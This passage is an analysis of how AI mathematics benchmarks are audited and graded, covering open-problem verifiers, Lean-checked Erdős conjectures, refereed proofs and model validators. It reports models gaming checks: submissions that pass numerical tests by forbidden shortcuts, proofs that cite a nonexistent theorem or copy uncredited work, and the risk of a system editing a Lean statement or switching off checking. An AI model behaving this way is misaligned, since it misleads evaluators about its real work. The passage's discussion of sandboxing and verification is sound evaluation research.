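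By the end of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on the private part of FrontierMath's Tier 4, in a test run by Epoch AI. An excellent system and an accurate key would produce a perfect score, but so could a key that had drifted toward models' answers. The first explanation is much more likely here, because people reviewed the corrections and the answers are often long numbers or exact expressions, on which a model and a reviewer would seldom make the same mistake independently. Still, outsiders can't check most of the corrected keys, because the problems are private.

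### An audit that does not simply defer to the models

The following procedure combines features of these audits with safeguards against drift.

1. Save the current version of the test and define an error before looking for any. The definition should cover wrong answers, incomplete answers, missing assumptions, questions with several reasonable readings, and graders that reject correct answers.
2. Draw a random sample from the whole test, including questions that the leading models get right.
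3. Ask specialists to solve the sampled questions without seeing the key, the writer's explanation or any AI answer. Their results give an estimate of *e*.
4. Run several models from different developers on every question. Flag those on which the models agree with one another but not with the key, and those on which they object that information is missing.
5. Mix the flagged questions with unflagged ones and give them to specialists to solve, again without the key or any AI answer.
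6. If a specialist's answer differs from the key, ask a second specialist to compare the rival solutions without knowing which came from the writer, the first specialist or a model. The writer can then reply.
7. Change the key only if a person can derive the new answer or cite good evidence for it. If nobody can, mark the question as uncertain.
8. Publish a record of the changes, retest older models and report their scores on both versions.

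Blind review helps prevent the mistake in the example, where auditors replaced 10 correct keys. A specialist who has just read a fluent argument for an answer is likely to look for reasons why it works. Mixing in unflagged questions also helps, because reviewers who know that every question was flagged will expect to find errors.

Independent derivation also catches faults that nobody notices while reading, such as the unclear problems in Omni-MATH. It is expensive because a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days. A builder with little money should use the random sample to decide whether a full audit is necessary, then spend most of the remaining specialist time on the flagged questions.

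Of these safeguards, only checking questions on which the models matched the original key can find the 15 mistakes that the models shared with the writers. The example has 945 such questions, so a random sample of 100 would contain one or two of the mistakes on average. If specialists found no errors in the sample, the true error rate among the 945 could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The check therefore gives a rough estimate of the hidden error rate but leaves most of the errors in place.

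Omni-MATH includes a bad question that GPT-5 answered correctly. It asks for the smallest positive whole number that does not appear in any problem at a particular 2023 mathematics contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, which the question doesn't supply. The grader still awarded GPT-5 the point, so an auditor who looked only at wrong answers would have left the question in the test.

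Retesting matters because a correction can also change older models' scores. After Epoch fixed the wording of one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it reran every model that had scored above 10% on that tier. For another problem, the fault was in the grading program, so Epoch could regrade the answers it already had. This kind of correction takes very little work if every model's full answers have been saved.

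In mathematics, a computer-checked formal proof can sometimes make the answer key unnecessary. In other fields, step 7 is harder to satisfy the more specialised the question is. If only the writer can solve a question, no one else can derive the answer independently, so the question belongs in the uncertain group even if every model's answer matches the key.

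## Using unsolved mathematical problems as test questions

A benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems has no answer key, so its builders need another way to recognise a correct solution. They can choose problems whose solutions a program can check, or require a proof that a computer can verify line by line.

### Solutions that are hard to find but easy to check

Some problems have a generator–verifier gap, meaning that a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Every problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems has this gap. For each one, Epoch AI provides a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution without containing a solution. The simplest verifiers only check whether certain whole numbers satisfy an equation.

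The first of these problems that AI solved concerned hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points, called edges. In this problem, every point must belong to at least one edge. The aim is to use as many points as possible while ensuring that, for any selection of edges, at most *n* points lie in exactly one of the selected edges, where *n* is a fixed limit.

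With *n* = 2, three points are possible. Call them A, B and C, and let the edges be AB, BC and CA. One edge alone covers two points exactly once, so the count is two. Two edges cover their shared point twice and the other two points once, so the count is again two. All three edges cover every point twice, so the count is zero. A single edge ABC would break the rule, because it covers three points once.

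The mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had a recipe that works for every *n*, but they suspected that larger hypergraphs were possible. To solve the problem, a system had to supply an algorithm that beats their recipe by a fixed factor. A checker can run the algorithm for several values of *n* and confirm that each hypergraph has enough points, that every point is in an edge, and that no selection exceeds the limit. With 20 edges, a computer can quickly check the limit by trying all of the roughly one million selections. Finding the hypergraph by blind search is infeasible, because there are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to choose 20 edges on 60 points.

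Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian and Larson published their conjecture in 2019 and tried several times to settle it. In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian planned to write it up for publication. Epoch then gave the problem to three other models in its standard set-up, and each solved it at least some of the time. One reader objected that people who knew the subject had merely hit on the right prompt, but these results make that seem unlikely.

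### How much a solution is worth

Brian had placed the problem in the lowest of four tiers, which describe how much a solution would matter to mathematicians. Epoch AI has since defined the tiers as follows. The examples come from the first 14 problems.

| Tier | What Epoch AI means by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | Build graphs that prove a lower bound on a certain Ramsey number |
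| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical paper solved such a problem | Construct a family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points, in a setting called characteristic 3 |
| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetries of a group called M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | Give an algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

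Brian's problem was seven years old when AI solved it, so it would be too recent for even the lowest tier under this definition. When more than one tier seemed plausible, Epoch chose the lower one to avoid having to downgrade a problem after a system solved it.

Epoch AI also asked contributors how long the best-suited mathematician would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of solving the problem. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors warned that these guesses might be no better than noise, so they are a weak substitute for a human baseline.

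### Problems with no solution and verifiers that fail

Some of the problems are probably impossible. A program can confirm that an object has the required property, but not that no such object exists. Other objects may exist but be too large to check. Epoch estimates that the share of its problems that are unsolvable is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. It excluded problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, but kept some on which they disagree. One of them amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous question in geometry.

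By August 2026 the benchmark had 50 problems, 5 to 20 of which may be impossible, so nobody knows the highest score a perfect system could get.

A verifier can also be wrong. Epoch tests its verifiers on variants of the problems that have known solutions, but a verifier can work on an easy variant and still fail on the real problem. In July 2026 Epoch withdrew two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity".

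The opposite mistake is to accept an answer that passes the check without the mathematical advance the problem's author had in mind. Epoch listed several such cases before any system had solved a problem. A developer might use a month of supercomputer time on a search that needs little insight, or the system might rely on an old theorem the author had overlooked. Listing these reservations in advance made it harder for anyone to invent objections later to dismiss an unwelcome result.

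### HorizonMath: public verifiers and forbidden shortcuts

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* but published their verifiers. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, including ten with known solutions for calibration. AI agents compiled a long list of problems from the research literature, and experts narrowed it down. This cost much less than commissioning each problem from a mathematician.

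Some of the problems ask for an improvement on a published record. In one, the solver fills seven rows with six whole numbers each, starting every row at zero. The differences between pairs of numbers in the same row must all be distinct across the seven rows, and the largest number should be as small as possible. There are 105 such differences, so the largest number must be at least 105. The record is 112, and a program can check almost instantly whether an attempt beats it.

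Other problems require finding an object that may not exist, such as three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces all 100 possible pairs of symbols. Wang and colleagues put this problem in their easiest unsolved tier, although nobody knows whether three such squares exist, so their difficulty ratings are only a rough guide.

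Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate only approximately. One integral from physics has the value 1.77425…, and GPT-5.4 Pro proposed this formula for it:

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The formula matches the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

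A formula usually has to match the target to 20 digits, because shorter matches happen by chance. If a system tried ten million formulas with values spread evenly between 1 and 2, about 100 of them would match a target to five decimal places. A 20-digit match would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance, but it still would not be a proof. Wang and colleagues say that such formulas are best regarded as strong conjectures until someone proves them.

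A system can also match the digits without finding a formula, for example by submitting code that computes the integral numerically. Wang and colleagues prohibit this and use an AI model to detect it. GPT-5.4 Pro had 8 accepted solutions out of 113. Another 43 passed the numerical check but broke the rules, so without the AI check it would have scored 51. The AI checker makes mistakes, so the score depends on its accuracy as well as on the numerical check.

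The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved seven calibration problems and six of the 103 unsolved ones. Experts verified all six new results, three of which GPT-5.4 Pro had also produced. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved some of the unsolved problems at a lower setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. No other developer's model solved any.

Both benchmarks favour problems that ask for a concrete object or method. Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, so they do not fit this format. Epoch acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at problems that do fit. Epoch's problems also lean towards combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and number theory.

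### Accepting a proof or a disproof in Lean

A computer can also check a proof of a general statement if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to turn 68 open conjectures into a benchmark, which Epoch AI released in September 2026. The conjectures come from problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. A system solves one by proving or disproving it.

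Problem 74 shows how accepting a negation removes a weakness of verifiers. It concerns networks of dots joined by lines. A network is bipartite if its dots can be coloured with two colours so that joined dots always have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite networks in which every finite part can be made bipartite by deleting a few lines. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grew with the size of the part.

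OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough, so the suspected network does not exist. A verifier that could only check examples of such a network would have failed every submission, but Lean could confirm the proof.

A task can still be impossible, mainly if neither the conjecture nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms. This can happen, but it is a smaller worry than Epoch's 10–40%.

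### How Bloom chose the 68 conjectures

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. When Bloom chose the set, the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were open. Bloom had criticised people for using the whole list as a benchmark, because many of its problems were obscure and turned out to need only small changes to known techniques. For the new set, Bloom looked for the most difficult and interesting problems. Solving any one of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had done it.

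The choice of problems reflects one expert's taste, as Bloom acknowledges. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so one new idea could conceivably solve several. Three others concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark includes a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 6 would settle all three and could add more than four percentage points to a system's score.

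Someone also has to translate each conjecture into Lean accurately, because a correct proof of a mistranslated statement may solve a different problem. Fifty of the statements came from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI warned in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that some errors might remain and said it was looking for more expert reviewers.

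### Keeping the checker away from the system

A system that can edit files might change the question instead of answering it. It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. It could also use a Lean setting that switches off part of the checking.

Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this by running each attempt in two isolated environments without internet access. The system works in the first, which has mathematical software and the text of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Only the system's finished Lean code goes to the second, where a program called Comparator checks it against a clean copy of Lean.

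Comparator accepts a proof only if it meets these conditions:

- it proves exactly the original statement, with every definition unchanged;
- it uses no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms;
- every step passes when Lean's core checker, the kernel, goes through the whole proof again.

A reader who accepts a result must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the separation between the environments. But these are the same for all 68 conjectures, whereas each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems has its own checking program.

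This certainty requires extra work from the system, which has to find a proof and then write it in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, was 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A system may therefore find a correct argument but run out of time or money before it can submit a Lean proof. Epoch chose not to use Lean for its earlier benchmark partly for this reason.

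### Two solutions out of 68

Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money or a different set-up. Counting every attempt, it solved five conjectures:

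| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The $10,000 figure is more useful for comparing models, because the same $300 limit applied to every model's score. The $44,000 figure is a better guide to the cost of continuing to work on the harder problems, although it also includes the cost of re-solving problems that GPT-6 Astra had already solved. Much of the money was spent on 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that the model never solved.

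The $10,000 figure also depends on an accounting decision. OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered the run at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545–572. To correct for this, they counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. Including that disproof and the run's full cost of roughly $37,000 gives about $12,000 per solution.

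A score of 2 out of 68 is 2.9%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 10.2%. For the models that solved none, the interval is 0% to 5.3%. Both intervals are calculated as if the conjectures were a random sample of similar problems. They are not, so the uncertainty about other problems is greater.

These intervals overlap. If GPT-6 Astra and one of the other models were equally able and had solved two conjectures between them, both solutions would come from Astra about 25% of the time. The repeat attempts are better evidence against luck, because Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four.

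The scores are for five models as of the end of August 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems, so anyone who uses the set now should first check Bloom's website to see which conjectures are still open.

### What announced solutions leave out

Most of the famous AI results in mathematics did not come from a benchmark. A company or a user announced them after a system had succeeded. For Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, such announcements are poor evidence of how capable AI is in general. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, made four criticisms:

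- people announce successes but not failures;
- they often do not disclose the computing cost or the number of attempts;
- readers can't tell how much human experts helped;
- some of the solution may already have been in the literature.

Events earlier in 2026 support these criticisms. In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. Only 1–2% of the attempts had succeeded, mostly on easier problems, but the successes went viral. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* recounts an earlier case in which OpenAI researchers said a model had "found" a solution. The model had found it in a published paper.

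Those success rates are now out of date. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics (*Calabi-Yau at 50*, 2026). An internal model had solved the problems within weeks. According to Hindustan Times (2026), OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved about 9%.

This 9% and GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős measure different things. Bloom chose 68 problems for their difficulty and importance, and a system had to write every solution in Lean. OpenAI's list was much broader, and only 127 of the 372 solutions had Lean proofs on the day of the release. Those 127 are about 3% of the problems attempted, but the match with Astra's score is probably a coincidence, since the problems were different and OpenAI planned to add more Lean proofs.

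OpenAI's release met some of Tao's demands:

| What a reader needs to know | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems did the system fail? | All 68 are public, with the result for each | OpenAI gave the number attempted but did not identify the failures |
| What did it cost? | The limit was $300 per attempt, but the GPT-6 Astra attempts that reached it really cost $545–572; the paper gives the cost of each success | On average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
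| How much did people help? | Not at all, and the code is public | The agents worked autonomously; OpenAI published reasoning summaries for ten results |
| Was the solution already known? | Not as far as anyone knew in August 2026 | The problems were open; OpenAI promised better citations in future |
| How do other models compare? | Five models attempted the same problems | OpenAI reported results for one internal model |

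The most important omission is the list of problems the model failed to solve. That list would show mathematicians which fields and kinds of argument the model still can't handle, and would let other developers try the same 4,000 problems. Without it, the release is much stronger evidence of AI's abilities than of its limits.

A score on a fixed benchmark can also be a poor forecast. For example, a score of 3% on 68 problems under a $300 limit would not have suggested that a single release would contain 372 solutions. The most impressive announcements come from models and budgets that outside testers rarely have, so these announcements are often the first evidence that something is possible, and controlled tests then help show how common it is.

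### The mathematicians' objection

Some mathematicians object to the practice even when the measurement is sound. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter on 11 September 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Tao (2026) posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other people had signed it.

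The letter says that AI companies are harming mathematics by pushing to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. The signatories argue that famous problems serve as landmarks. Solving one has usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then study, simplify and teach. The purpose was always to understand the subject better, and a solution was a sign that someone did. If companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, they may close off promising lines of research without adding that understanding. The signatories also complain that companies rush out announcements without properly crediting earlier work.

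Tao's essay explains the mechanism by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tao describes five stages in the life of a solution: finding it, verifying it, explaining it clearly, persuading other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory. A verifier or a Lean proof deals only with the second stage. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has confirmed the proof.

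The five Erdős solutions show how much work remains after a proof passes. Problem 1 asks how tightly one can pack whole numbers if every subset must have a different sum, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture with an argument about matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found that version more natural. Bloom expects it to take some time to understand the proof of problem 571 and how it relates to earlier work. One mathematician can do this kind of work for five solutions, but doing it for 372 would take a large part of the profession.

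Others think that mathematics will adapt. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the objections will become less convincing over time. Mathematicians already accept some results whose proofs no individual can fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages. Nguyen is right that understanding can be a collective effort, but the classification took many people decades, so the example does little to answer the complaint about speed.

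OpenAI responded by changing how it releases results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October papers, says the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. OpenAI also set up procedures for correcting and citing the papers and promised to fund workshops on them. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how, for three further discoveries on 26 October, it asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results. The company now calls its manuscripts a form of raw research data.

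Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, a Polish article on the new terms, reports that the experts sign no secrecy agreements and that OpenAI claims no academic credit for its models' discoveries. The experts are not paid for their work in the groups. OpenAI gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation for workshops and similar programmes.

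These changes address the complaints about explanation and credit, but they don't answer the central objection, because OpenAI still says it is important to evaluate its internal models on mathematics. A company that accepted the objection would attempt fewer problems, or ask the people working on a problem before setting thousands of agents to solve it.

The objection is weaker for small benchmarks. The mathematicians who propose problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems want them solved, and when a system solves one, Epoch AI tells the mathematicians so that they can help explain the solution. A benchmark builder can also ask other researchers in the field whether a student is relying on the problem for a thesis.

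### How a benchmark of open problems gets used up

Unlike an ordinary exam question, which can test many systems, an open problem can show only once that a system has gone beyond everything people knew. This is because the solution then becomes public, and later systems can look it up or learn it in training.

Epoch removes a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems once a person or an AI solves it. It removed one before the benchmark was finished. If a task is to beat a record, Epoch retires it after the first improvement, because nobody has yet tried as hard to beat the new record as the old one. Epoch therefore reports which problems AI has solved and does not give each model a percentage score.

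As systems solve more problems, those with no solution make up a growing share of the ones left. Suppose 10 of 50 problems, or 20%, have no solution. After systems have solved 35 of the others, 10 of the remaining 15, or 67%, have no solution. Systems could then appear to stop improving because few solvable problems are left. A benchmark builder can delay this by adding new problems and removing any that mathematicians prove have no solution.

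FrontierMath Erdős keeps problems in the benchmark after they are solved, but accounts for the chance that a model saw the solutions in training. If a conjecture was solved before a model's training cutoff, testers can leave it out and compare all models on the rest. The remaining problems will be harder on average, because earlier systems failed to solve them. For example, a new model that solves 2 of the remaining 63 has probably done something harder than GPT-6 Astra did when it solved 2 of 68, though the scores are almost the same. To compare the models fairly, testers need to rerun the older ones on the same 63 problems, or at least recalculate their scores.

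New problems are also getting harder to supply. Companies and benchmark builders draw on the same stock, and a single release can remove hundreds of candidates. Wang and colleagues used AI to search the literature, which makes replacements easier to find. But someone still has to judge whether a problem matters, and choosing 68 good ones from 652 took a specialist like Bloom.

### Solving questions that other people chose

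In all these benchmarks, people have already done an important part of the research. Erdős or another mathematician thought of the question, and an expert judged that the answer would matter. The system receives a precise statement and only has to settle it.

In much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that formulating a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. A system has to do some of this to complete a long proof, so solving open problems is partial evidence that it can choose promising directions. But according to Epoch AI, even the most impressive AI results by July 2026 had applied known techniques and had not required new theory.

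The marking rules can also deny credit for answering a different but worthwhile question. Suppose a system shows that one of the 68 conjectures would imply the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Mathematicians would often treat this result as definitive, because it explains why nobody has been able to prove the original conjecture. FrontierMath Erdős gives no credit for it, because the system has proved neither the conjecture nor its negation.

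## Grading answers that no key or proof can settle

A program can grade an answer by comparing it with a key, running a verifier or checking a proof in Lean. Most expert work, such as a proof in ordinary prose, a diagnosis, a research plan or a forecast, has to be graded another way. The options range from having a panel of specialists judge everything to waiting for events to settle the matter with hardly any human judgement.

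### Specialist referees

The First Proof project grades AI proofs much as a mathematics journal would. For its second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research. They already had a solution of at most eight pages to each problem but had not published it, so a system could not look it up.

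Four AI systems had 24 hours to write proofs without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models many times to draft and check an answer. One harness lost an answer because of a technical failure, which left 39 submissions.

Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. Each submission was labeled with an animal's name so that they did not know which system had written it. Two or three specialists rated each submission as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. Editors then settled on a verdict, and a submission passed if it needed minor revisions at most. If specialists were unsure whether an error was minor, the editors told them to ask themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician's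 fix without checking it.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the AI run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass.

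Grading the answers required specialists. In a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting this error, which hid the hardest part of the problem. On a geometry problem, the same system quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, and credited it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem.

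Even specialists can disagree about what deserves a pass. ProofCouncil's answer to one problem depended on a claim that its citations did not establish. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

On another problem, ProofCouncil passed with a partial answer. The problem is to find the probabilities *p* for which an inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The contributors could prove it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although they suspected it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees judged this correct and new. Whether it counts as solving the problem is a matter of opinion, since nobody has a complete answer.

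*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often the referees disagreed. It used their reports to build a test for automatic proof checkers, dropping one system whose proofs were full of errors and keeping only the proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of the 29 or 30 proofs from the other systems. Some of the disagreement was harmless, as when one referee called a proof flawless and another asked for minor revisions.

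Refereeing is also slow compared with the systems it grades. If all thirty referees worked for both days, they spent 60 specialist-days on 39 submissions, or about a day and a half on each. At that rate, the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take about 1,100 specialist-days. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, all from the group without Lean proofs. Longer proofs take even longer to referee. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI is holding back a 1,147-page AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

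In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, referees could give a wrong proof a negative mark, while a blank answer scored zero. If a correct proof earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a system gains on average only by submitting proofs that are more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong proof loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. The results on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page show that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

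Referees in that round also marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. In June, referees had found a fault that a verifier would not detect. Some answers copied a mathematician's argument, down to the labels, without crediting the paper it came from.

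The two rounds are hard to compare because the later one had different problems, longer proofs and a new marking scheme. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who worked on the UCLA harness, advises against combining the rounds' results into one success rate. Later attempts at the June problems are also hard to compare. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) credits a system called Ansatz with nine full solutions and a pass on the coin-toss problem. The graders compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers and the referees' summaries. This takes much less work than refereeing, but it can miss a faulty step in a proof that reaches the right conclusion.

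### Models screen, people check

If specialists are scarce, a model can screen the answers first and pass only the promising ones to them. Nie and colleagues designed UQ, a benchmark of unsolved questions, this way. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They kept the 33,916 questions that were at least two years old and had no answers but plenty of views and votes.

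GPT-4o then attempted each question, and another model, o4-mini, judged whether the attempt was likely to be right, whether an expert could probably solve the question, and whether the question was clear and had an objective answer. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500. A question that went unanswered on the site isn't necessarily unsolved, because someone who never saw it may know the answer. For example, a novelist would recognize their own book from a half-remembered plot even if no visitor to the site could.

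Nie and colleagues call their graders validators because their main aim is to rule out wrong answers rather than prove any answer right. A model checks an answer's facts and logic. It also checks whether the question can be inferred from the answer, which can expose an answer to a different question. The model makes these judgements several times or reconsiders them. The validator then combines the results by majority vote, by unanimous vote, or by requiring an answer to pass one check before it reaches the next.

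To measure how well models validate answers, Nie and colleagues used 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam. Models judged one another's answers without seeing the key. From weaker to stronger models, accuracy at judging answers rose faster than accuracy at producing them, which is encouraging for this approach. But accuracy can be misleading. If a model gets 10% of the questions right, a validator that rejects all its answers is 90% accurate. Errors in the exam's key also distort the measurement.

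The best model's answers passed validation on 15% of UQ's questions, or about 75 of the 500. Early human checks confirmed that some of these were correct. The pass rate can be much higher than the accuracy. Suppose a system gets 20 of 500 questions right, and a validator accepts 80% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones. The validator passes 16 right answers and about 58 wrong ones, so the pass rate is about 15% while the accuracy is 4%. Reviewers then read 74 answers instead of 500, but they never see four of the right ones.

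Models have become fairly good at finding faults in proofs. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of errors in 17 proofs that reviewers had found flawed and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. A flawed proof got a worse rating than a correct one 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to help decide which proofs to read first, but much too low to decide whether a proof is correct.

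Many mathematicians already use AI this way. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, who leads the ProofCouncil team, reports the results of an AI search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim. Of 137 papers from August and September, two did (1.5%). Gehrunger says that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, which may explain part of the drop. If so, the later papers may still have just as many errors of the kind that models miss.

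Screening can also fail because of technical errors. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three models voted on each proof. Two models examined one proof and rejected it. The third never read it because of a technical error, but the software recorded the error as a rejection, so the vote looked unanimous. This proof was in fact wrong, but the same fault could hide a correct answer from the human reviewers, so a builder should record "no verdict" separately from rejections.

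### When the experts' opinion is the key

A research proposal less clearly has a correct grade than a proof, which is right or wrong even if referees disagree about it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence matched other researchers' preferences 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored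 at least two points apart, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice in 77% of these pairs.

Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose correctly in 60% of the 92 pairs. The standard error is about 5 points, so if all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would still have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably did have some skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. Still, this record is too weak to justify letting a model decide which research to fund.

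Baig and colleagues found that one reason for the low scores was that models focused on how well each proposal answered a question about a research problem, even though the instructions said not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

The labels may be poor. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. When a model disagrees with the researchers, someone would have to carry out the proposed research to find out which was right.

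### Specialists who can only rule answers out

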